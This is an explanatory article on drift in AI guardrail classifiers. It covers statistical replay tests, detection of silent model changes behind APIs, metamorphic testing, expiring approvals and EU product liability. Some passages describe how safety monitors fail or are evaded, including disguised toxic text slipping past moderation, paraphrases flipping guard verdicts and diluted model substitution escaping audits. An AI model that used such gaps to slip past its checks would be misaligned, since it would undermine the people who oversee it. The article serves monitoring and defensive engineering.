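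Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use the exact version of the test to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. When they compressed part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory, its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, with a $p$ of about 0.00002. They could detect drops as small as 0.3 points. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They didn't test guardrails, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no result.

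A more lenient guardrail isn't necessarily less accurate, so the labels are needed to check accuracy. Suppose 14 of the 18 newly allowed messages were acceptable and 4 were violations, while 4 of the 6 newly blocked messages were acceptable and 2 were violations. The update then produced 16 positive flips and 8 negative ones. The exact test on that split gives $p\approx0.15$, so the replay shows a change in strictness but no clear change in accuracy.

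McNemar's test can miss drift because it measures only the imbalance between flips in the two directions. With 12 flips in each direction, the statistic is 0, although 24 verdicts have changed. The operator therefore also has to compare the total number of flips with the noise baseline, which is the number of messages on which unchanged runs differ. A total of 24 flips is strong evidence of a change if the baseline is 2, but weak evidence if it is 20, because a count of that size easily varies by 4 or 5 between pairs of runs.

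Two runs of the same configuration are equally likely to differ in either direction, so 20 noisy flips should split roughly 10 to 10. A split of 18 to 6 would therefore look suspicious even with that much noise. This holds only if the operator produces both sets of verdicts the same way, such as with one run each or a majority of five runs each.

Repeated runs can also show which messages' verdicts have changed. Suppose the guardrail blocked a message in all five runs before the update and in none of the five after it. Even if each verdict were as random as a coin toss, a complete reversal in either direction would happen only once in 512 tries. A drop from three blocks in five runs to two could easily happen by chance, so it isn't evidence of a change.

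### What a clean result rules out

A replay that finds no flips doesn't prove that there are none in the operator's traffic. If a fraction $f$ of all messages would flip, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is $(1-f)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest flip rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$
(1-f)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%
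$$

On a million messages a day, 1% is 10,000 flips. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages without a flip.

This bound applies only to a random sample, and the set of near-threshold messages isn't one. Its flip rate will usually be much higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. The operator can keep a second, random set, or weight the results by how common each kind of message is. If near-threshold messages make up 2% of traffic and 15% of them flip, while no others do, the overall flip rate is 0.3%.

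### Changing one factor at a time

Once the replay has shown drift, the operator has to find out whether the new model or the new policy text caused it. One method starts from the old configuration and replays the set twice, once with only the new model and once with only the new policy text. Another starts from the new configuration and reverses one change at a time.

The two methods can give different results for the same message. In this example, the threshold is a log-odds of 0, and each of the two changes adds 0.3 to the log-odds of both messages.

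| Configuration | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old policy | −0.5, allow | −0.2, allow |
| New model, old policy | −0.2, allow | +0.1, block |
| Old model, new policy | −0.2, allow | +0.1, block |
| New model, new policy | +0.1, block | +0.4, block |

For message A, neither change alone flips the verdict, so an operator who starts from the old configuration and tries one change at a time won't find the cause. For message B, either change is enough, so an operator who starts from the new configuration can reverse either one without restoring the old verdict. These results are confusing because the threshold turns a gradual shift into a yes or no, not because the model and policy influence each other's effect.

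Comparing log-odds instead of verdicts resolves it. If the effects simply add up, this quantity is zero:

$$
I=\ell_{\text{both}}-\ell_{\text{model}}-\ell_{\text{policy}}+\ell_{\text{old}}
$$

where the subscripts say what has changed. It is zero for both messages, so the operator can attribute a shift of 0.3 to each change.

When $I$ is far from zero, the changes interact. Suppose the shop deleted its ban on discussing security tags in March, but its guardrail kept blocking questions about them, as DynaGuard did in most such tests. In June the shop installed a model that follows the policy more closely, and those questions started to pass. Someone who replayed only the June update would attribute the flips to the new model, although they also depend on the March deletion.

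To find every interaction among model version, temperature, policy text and context, the operator has to test all $2^4=16$ combinations of old and new settings. Replaying 2,000 messages five times under each one takes 160,000 calls. Changing one factor at a time takes only 60,000, because it needs six configurations: the old one, four with a single change, and the new one. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) needed 22,140 evaluations to test 27 combinations of prompt constraints on 164 programming problems with five models. It compared conditions with McNemar's test.

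If the vendor has retired the old model, half of the 16 configurations can't be run, and the operator has only the verdicts and scores from before the change. This may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If each call reads 1,000 tokens at $0.50 per million, 160,000 calls cost about $80, though a guardrail that writes out its reasoning would cost more. Using only the 200 messages closest to the threshold cuts the number of calls to 16,000.

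Those old scores can still hint at the cause. A higher sampling temperature increases run-to-run flips and, if the API applies it to the reported probabilities, shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. If only questions about theft shift, a reworded clause on theft is the more likely cause. Flips confined to long conversations suggest a change in what the software passes on. None of these patterns is conclusive, because a new model can produce any of them.

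### What to record with each verdict

An operator can replay a message later only if they recorded what the guardrail received and how it was configured. Software-engineering researchers have had trouble reproducing studies that use LLMs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 conference papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five had results that could be fully reproduced.

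Their guidelines ask researchers to report the model version, settings, prompts and records of each session. A guardrail's log needs similar information:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model version named in the response, and date | Shows whether an alias has moved or a router has substituted another model |
| Temperature, top-p limit and seed | Allows a replay with the same sampling settings |
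| Hash of the policy text and system prompt | Shows whether the instructions have changed |
| Hash of the message and of its context | Shows whether the guardrail received the same text |
| Score and threshold | Show how close the decision was, and whether the score or the threshold moved |
| Verdict, action and any error code | Separate a real block from a timeout |
| Version of the software that assembles the input | Helps to explain a change in the assembled text |

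A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody can rebuild a long text from its hash, so the operator still needs the saved policy versions and the full text of the replay set. Hashing customers' messages gives them some privacy, but an outsider could still work out a short one by hashing likely messages until one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents that.

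Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models can change while their version identifiers stay the same, so even a complete log may not allow an exact replay.

### Monitoring without labels

Labeling is expensive, so most of a guardrail's traffic never gets labeled. An operator can still track the block rate and the distribution of scores. If the shop's guardrail blocks 200 of 10,000 messages on a typical day, chance usually moves that number by about 14. A jump to 300 is too large to be chance, but it could come from holiday traffic rather than a change in the guardrail.

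The distribution of scores can show a change that is hard to see in the block rate. An update that adds 0.1 to every message's log-odds may flip few verdicts, but on a large volume of traffic the operator can detect the 0.1 rise in the average.

Both measures miss flips that cancel out. If the question about tags and the question about returning a coat swap scores, neither the block rate nor the histogram changes. *HAPI* (2022), which collected commercial classifiers' predictions from 2020 to 2022, found that a Microsoft service for recognising emotions in faces changed 3% of its predictions on one dataset while its accuracy hardly moved. Scores did signal a shift in other cases. For example, the average confidence of Google's service for spoken commands fell on every dataset tested. But steady confidence doesn't rule out a problem. When noise reduced the toxicity classifier to guessing,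 its confidence stayed high.

Replaying a small fixed set of messages every day detects drift better and also needs no labels. With 200 messages, it takes 73,000 calls a year. Changes in traffic can't affect the result, and comparing verdicts message by message reveals flips in opposite directions that would cancel out in the overall flag rate. Frequent testing requires a stricter threshold than $p<0.05$, which would produce about 18 false alarms a year with daily tests and 438 with hourly ones.

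### Detecting silent changes behind an API

A vendor can change a hosted model without telling its customers, who may take a long time to notice. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks. Researchers have developed several tests for such changes, but tried them on general-purpose models and ordinary classifiers rather than on guardrails.

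In an early study of drift, *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same data to commercial speech, sentiment and facial-emotion classifiers in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, and sometimes fell. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on one set of spoken digits, partly because it misclassified "four" as "five" more often.

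These researchers tracked each kind of error separately. For a guardrail, that means counting false positives and false negatives instead of relying on overall accuracy. They also grouped the data by correct label and difficulty, then sampled most from the large groups with the least predictable results. This matched the precision of random sampling with at least 50% fewer queries, and sometimes 90% fewer.

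Language models write long answers, so a test has to compare whole distributions of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, which can be the same API on two dates. They then measure the distance

$$
D=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]
$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are two answers to the same prompt from the first source, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the second, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the sources are identical, answers match as often between sources as within them, and $D$ is close to zero. To judge whether $D$ is too large for chance, software shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates it. For a guardrail that writes only "safe" or "unsafe", $D$ simply measures how much the frequency of each label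 has changed.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released models. The test can't identify the cause, but compression or a faulty setting would be enough to produce such a difference.

The test is weaker when only some requests go to a different model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls "dilution". If a tenth of requests go elsewhere, ten calls have a 35% chance of missing the other model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when a compressed model answered 20% of requests. It also warns that differences in the software running a model can cause false alarms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test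 to resellers of OpenAI and other models, cautions that the test covers only the samples collected and that a pass doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results on dilution. Its method calculates how likely the returned text is under the advertised model, and it detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests that cost cents. On 26 honest services, it kept false alarms within its limit. The auditor runs the calculation on their own machine, so the method seems to suit guardrails built on open-weight models but not those built on private ones.

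Probabilities are a more sensitive signal than text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this ten times for each of the two dates, and average over tokens the gap between the two mean values:

$$
S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\big|
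$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s mean log-probabilities on the two dates. One arbitrary letter is enough input because training usually changes all of a model's weights, which affects its output even on unrelated prompts. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Running it every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for a short algebra exam.

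The researchers then monitored 189 services from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services. They could not confirm the changes, and when they asked four providers about earlier ones, two didn't reply and two declined to share details. 160 of the 189 services showed no changes, although the researchers call undisclosed changes "pervasive", and they tracked each service for less than three months on average. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

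For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, the model alternates between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change in its weights makes it settle on one. If the choice is between two labels, their formula for the evidence in one call reduces to

$$
p_T(1-p_T)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2
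$$

where $p_T$ is the chance of "unsafe" at temperature $T$ and $\delta$ is a small shift in the log-odds. At a temperature of 0.1, a call on a tied message gives about 5,500 times as much evidence as a call on a message that scores 0.73. At a temperature of 1, it gives only 1.3 times as much. This strengthens the case for near-threshold messages in a replay set, especially for guardrails that write a word at low temperature.

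Their test uses five such prompts with three calls each. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 a year per service.

This kind of monitoring is easy when the guardrail returns scores, because the operator can store the scores of a few fixed messages and compare them every day. An alarm shows only that something has changed, and a single training step may set it off without flipping any verdicts. The operator then needs a full paired replay to see whether verdicts changed.

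The fixed messages also become less useful when the model changes, because the prompts that produced ties on one model were hardly more likely than others to produce them on a different model. Messages that are hard for people to judge may also be hard for most guardrails to classify, but many of the old model's near-ties will be clear cases for the new one. The operator should therefore choose new near-threshold messages after each update and keep the old ones for comparison.

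## When does drift become a defect?

In engineering, a defect is a failure to meet a requirement. A kettle that takes four minutes to boil is defective if its specification requires three minutes, but not if it allows five. Similarly, 24 flips in a replay of 2,000 messages may show that a guardrail has drifted, but whether the guardrail is defective depends on what its operator or vendor has said it must do. Many operators and vendors have never stated such a requirement.

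### Three requirements

One possible requirement is stability, meaning that the verdict must not change when only irrelevant things change. If the shop's guardrail allows "How do people get the security tags off clothes?", it should also allow "How do you take a security tag off clothes?". Nor should the verdict depend on the time of day or the other requests on the server.

Another is responsiveness, which means the verdict must change when something relevant changes. A guardrail that still blocks questions about tags after the shop has dropped its ban on them isn't responsive, however stable its verdicts are.

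Stability and responsiveness can't both hold without exception. If someone alters a message in tiny steps, from one the guardrail should allow to one it should block, no single step seems to matter. Stability therefore requires the same verdict after each step, but responsiveness requires a different verdict at the end. The verdict has to change at some step, and people will disagree about which one.

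That is one reason for the last requirement, which is to set numerical limits. An operator might accept a false positive rate of 0.5%, run-to-run flips on 0.2% of ordinary traffic, and negative flips on 0.1% after an update. The operator chooses these numbers, but without them nobody can say whether 24 flips are too many.

### Testing without a label for every message

Checking verdicts normally requires a label for each message. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how two outputs relate to each other. The tester picks an alteration whose effect on the right verdict is known, runs the original and altered messages, and reports every pair that breaks the expected relation:

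$$
v(x')=v(x)\ \text{ if } x' \text{ only rewords } x,\qquad s(x^{+})\ge s(x)\ \text{ if } x^{+} \text{ adds evidence of a violation}
$$

The first relation tests stability and the second tests responsiveness. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits CheckList, a method for testing language software, with introducing both, as "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. For the shop, a directional test could add "I've hidden the coat under my jacket" to a thousand questions about tags and check that no score falls.

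A stability test gives a minimum error count. If rewording a message doesn't change the correct verdict, then whenever a pair has two different verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If 60 of 1,000 pairs have different verdicts, at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 3%, are wrong. The test can't show which verdict in each pair is wrong, and it misses pairs in which both are wrong.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to commercial moderation software in *MTTM*. They studied how people disguise toxic text in 2,000 real messages and derived eleven alterations that leave a text recognisably toxic. They then altered texts that were already toxic, so the software should have flagged every result. Google's product missed up to 83.9% of them, Huawei's up to 82.5% and Baidu's up to 51%. Retraining a model on altered texts cut the share it missed to between 0% and 5.9%, without reducing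 its accuracy on the original test set.

Those are the highest rates for each product, and the alterations imitate deliberate evasion. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a milder test, ordinary rewording, in *Guarding the Meaning*. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and ran six guard models on the paraphrases. In their opening example, a guard gives the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 2% chance of being unsafe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a 59% chance.

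The table shows the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict, using the larger version of each guard and a threshold of 0.5.

| Guard model | Original score up to 0.25 | In between | Original score 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 24% | 60% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50% | 39% |

Responses that a guard classified as safe with high confidence almost never flipped. The high figures in the other two columns probably come from few responses (83% is rounded from 83.33%, which five out of six would give). The same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so a few flips may be correct because the meaning changed.

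Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all paraphrases of a response alike. When they used the average score as the target, verdicts rarely flipped, but the guards moved towards calling everything safe and their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. As with rewordings of a policy, passing a stability test proves little on its own, so an operator also needs directional tests and some labelled examples.

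### Which flips are faults?

The strictest view is that every flip on an unchanged message is a fault, whichever verdict is right. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) make the best case for a similar view in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and about 30% of texts got a verdict that depended on the seed. They compare this to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. Such a judge, they argue, wrongs even the people who get the right verdict, because a restriction on speech should follow from a rule. They base this argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which they concede primarily binds states rather than companies.

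That evidence also shows why forbidding flips isn't enough. Each of those classifiers could give repeatable verdicts once trained, but the verdicts on 30% of texts would still depend on an arbitrary seed. A customer could therefore get the same verdict from a guardrail every day without there being a reason for it.

Others would count only flips to a wrong verdict as defects, since those do the harm. Vendors could then correct mistakes without being accused of causing faults, but most improved models would still count as defective. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family as toxicity classifiers, treating each pair as an old and a new version. In 87.9% of the comparisons where accuracy rose, at least one correct verdict became wrong.

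Ma and colleagues conclude that some individual verdicts will flip, and that a test should fail only when a measure such as accuracy changes by more than a set amount. They apply this rule to slices of the data, such as severe insults or messages about politics, instead of the whole test set. Their argument doesn't depend on the models they used, which are now obsolete.

The three views disagree about some common cases.

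| Case | Every flip is a fault | Only flips to a wrong verdict are | Only a breached limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail draws its verdict on the question about tags at random | Fault | Fault whenever "allow" turns into "block" | Fault if run-to-run flips exceed the limit |
| An update reduces errors overall but releases threats against staff | Fault | Fault | Fault only if threats have their own limit |
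| A reworded prompt doubles the number of blocks | Fault | Depends on the labels | Fault if there is a limit on flips or blocks |
| An earlier turn changes the verdict | Fault | No fault if the new verdict is right | No fault if required changes don't count towards the limit |

The strict view is the most appealing one for random verdicts. Counting only wrong flips requires a correct label for each message, and reviewers may disagree on it. A limit on flips avoids that problem, but the customer who paid for the coat still gets an answer on one attempt and an error on the next. If 0.4% of traffic is this close to the threshold, those messages alone use up a 0.2% limit, because two calls on the same message disagree half the time. Reading the score instead of sampling a one-word verdict removes most of these flips and takes almost no extra work, so an operator has little reason to tolerate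 them.

Whether an update is acceptable can depend on whether error limits apply to all messages together or to each category. Suppose errors on 10,000 test messages fall from 400 to 300, but the guardrail now catches only 30 of 50 threats against staff, down from 48. This update passes an overall limit. It fails a strict rule that treats any changed verdict as a defect, but so would an update that corrected 100 errors and introduced none.

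Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this. On 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the negative flips were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Severe cases accounted for 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the negative flips among them. A limit for each category would reveal such a problem, though tests on rare categories are noisy. If the guardrail had stopped catching only 3 of the 50 threats and had not started catching any others, the exact test would give $p=0.25$.

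Suppose rewording the prompt raises blocks from 2% to 4% of the same stored messages. If the new wording means the same as the old, at least 2% of the messages have a wrong verdict under one of the two prompts. The new prompt may be faulty, or it may be catching violations that the old one missed. Either way, the guardrail has failed the stability requirement, and only labels can show which version to keep. The same question remains open for Zhang's twelve prompts.

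The last case counts against the strict view. "How do I get it off without damaging it?" should get a different verdict after a confession to theft, so a guardrail that never changed its verdict would be defective. The extra false negatives that She and colleagues produced with harmless Wikipedia passages do count as defects, because the passages were irrelevant. An operator has to decide which context is relevant before running the test, because it is too easy to explain away any flip afterwards.

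A defect is therefore best defined by limits that apply to each category separately, exclude required changes and cover run-to-run flips. The limits should also be much tighter on clear cases, where a flip can't be excused on the grounds that the message was borderline. Ma and colleagues ran the same prompt 20 times to measure a model's consistency, and found that 63.8% of negative flips involved messages on which it had given the same answer every time. Gomez and colleagues found that their classifiers disagreed even on texts that human annotators labelled unanimously.

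### Approvals that expire

A verdict can also become wrong without changing. Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds, and a guardrail checks each one first. The guardrail approves a refund for a coat because the order shows no earlier refund. Before the assistant issues it, an employee refunds the same coat by hand, and the customer gets the money twice. If the operator replays the stored input, the guardrail approves it again, so a paired replay doesn't reveal the error.

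Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, call the missing property "verdict freshness", meaning that a verdict must still be valid when somebody acts on it. They studied software that adjusts a running system, such as a network of sensors, and asks a language model to approve each adjustment. The system keeps changing while the model decides. If the software acts every 0.25 seconds and approval takes 2 seconds, the approval is eight steps old when it arrives.

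They used five simulators and rechecked each proposed action against the recorded state some steps later. Their paper separates three easily confused measurements.

| Measurement | Actions included | What it counts | Result after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All proposed actions | The verdict differs later, in either direction | 5.3% to 48.4% |
| Approval expiry | Approved actions that were acceptable when checked | The action is no longer acceptable | 3.4% to 24.7% |
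| Invalidity at use | All actions that a language model approved | The action is unacceptable when used, perhaps from the start | 11.5% to 36.8% |

The first two rows give the range across the simulators, with a fixed numerical rule as the judge. The last row gives the range across four language models in the sensor network simulator, so its figures combine expired approvals with ordinary mistakes. In that simulator, almost 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses, so a faster guardrail would hardly have helped.

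Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an estimated lifetime,

$$
\text{lifetime in steps}\approx\frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}
$$

with a cap for systems that have barely moved. Suppose an adjustment is acceptable while the network loses at most 10% of its data packets. If losses are at 6% and have been changing by 0.4 points a step, the approval lasts ten steps and survives a delay of eight. If they have been changing by 1 point a step, it lasts four, and the software falls back on a default action.

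This reduced approval expiry to between 0% and 1.8%. A low rate could simply mean that the method rejects too much, and the researchers checked its effect on performance in only one simulator. The method didn't change performance there, while a fixed deadline for all approvals made it clearly worse. They haven't tested the method on approvals from a language model, and a sudden change can still happen faster than the estimate can adjust.

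Outdated verdicts are rarely a problem for a filter that only reads chat messages, because the text doesn't change between being checked and being displayed. A guardrail that approves payments or deletions should be required to have a current verdict when the action is taken. The simplest safeguard is to check again immediately before acting, which takes a second call and adds a little delay.

### Who has to recalibrate?

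OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration. If the shop leaves its threshold at 0.5 after an update lowers every score without changing their order, violations can get through that a lower threshold would have caught.

In this case the fault is mostly the shop's. The vendor never promised that 0.5 would keep its meaning. Setting the threshold is the shop's responsibility, because only the shop knows its traffic and how many false alarms it can tolerate.

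If an update makes threats score below complaints about delivery, recalibrating won't help customers, and the vendor is responsible for the loss in quality despite its warning. The vendor is also responsible if its own flags start missing threats, because customers who rely on those flags have nothing to recalibrate.

A general warning that a model may change "over time" doesn't tell an operator which week to run a replay. The vendor knows the date, and one announcement can save thousands of customers from detecting the change themselves. A vendor that announces each update and keeps the old version available for a month can fairly expect customers to check their thresholds. That expectation is less fair if the vendor silently repoints an alias, even if its documentation includes the general warning.

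The customer with the coat hasn't agreed to any of this and probably doesn't know the vendor exists. The shop owes that customer a working assistant whichever company caused the error, and it can discuss the cause with the vendor.

### What the remedies cost

Pinning a version preserves its mistakes and works only until the vendor retires that version. OpenAI released the five models in the study by Ma and colleagues within 18 months, and by the end of 2023 it had already scheduled four of them for deprecation.

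Recalibrating before each release means running the guardrail on a set of labelled messages and choosing new thresholds. If two reviewers spend 30 seconds each on 2,000 messages, labelling takes 33 hours. The labels remain usable until the policy changes, so recalibrating for later releases takes much less time. Guardrails built on a general-purpose model may need a new prompt too. Ma and colleagues found that, on one of the datasets they used, a detailed prompt gave the best results with four successive models but scored 8.7 points lower than a prompt with examples on the fifth.

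Another option is to send uncertain messages, such as those scoring between 0.40 and 0.60, to human reviewers. An update that adds 0.4 to the log-odds can then move a message from "allow" to "review", but not straight to "block", because the review band is 0.81 wide in log-odds. Verdicts still flip at both edges of the band, but the flips do less damage. If 0.5% of a million daily messages fall in the band and each takes a minute to review, the work takes 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time reviewers. It is also hard to justify making a customer wait for a review of a question about a coat.

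A band of scores sent to human review catches few verdict changes if the guardrail is overconfident and puts nearly all its scores near 0 or 1. If the guardrail approves actions, an approval can also become outdated during the review, so the software should check the current state again after the reviewer agrees.

Fixed rules can decide clear cases instead of the model. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example for developers, a language model sorts text into "safe", "review" or "block". Software then blocks any text that contains an email address, a phone number or a banned keyword, whatever the model's verdict, and records the model's original reasoning. These blocks don't drift when the model changes. But the rules in this example can only make a verdict stricter, so they wouldn't help the customer with the coat. They would also block "Please send my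 receipt to" followed by an email address every time, which is consistent but wrong for a shop.

Vendors can train for stability directly, as Pinneri and Louizos did. When they used a training target more cautious than the average, their method raised accuracy on a separate benchmark for five of the six guards and reduced flips on ordinary paraphrases. But when they tested unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, flips among responses rated safe with high confidence rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. These increases seem to contradict their claim that the gains carry over to unseen styles.

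### Defects in European product liability law

"Defect" also has a legal meaning, which is narrower in some ways. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, so a hosted guardrail seems to qualify. The directive does not cover free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

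A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A guardrail that misses a dangerous message resembles a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire. One that blocks a harmless question is merely less useful, and under the recitals, defectiveness doesn't depend on fitness for use.

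Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the update is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A vendor could therefore be liable for the consequences if its update made a guardrail stop blocking a dangerous category of messages. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

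An update to a guardrail already on the market probably brings it under the new rules only if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless a product safety rule sets its own test, that means a change in performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates or increases a hazard.

Most wrong verdicts still fall outside the directive because it covers only certain kinds of damage. Only individuals can get compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't count by themselves. The customer with the coat has lost some time, and the shop may have lost a sale, so neither has a claim. Someone injured after a guardrail let through instructions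 for self-harm might have one, but would normally have to prove the defect and its link to the injury. A court can presume either one if it is excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

A recalibration warning would give a vendor little protection against such a claim, because contracts can't exclude liability to an injured person and warnings don't make a defective product safe. If the shop never adjusted its threshold, a liable vendor would still owe the victim the same amount, though it might recover part of the money from the shop if the shop is liable too.

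Courts haven't yet had to apply any of this to a guardrail. The shop's contract with the vendor and other national law still govern the shop's own losses. If the contract stated how many verdicts an update may flip, and in which categories, both sides could measure whether an update stayed within those limits.
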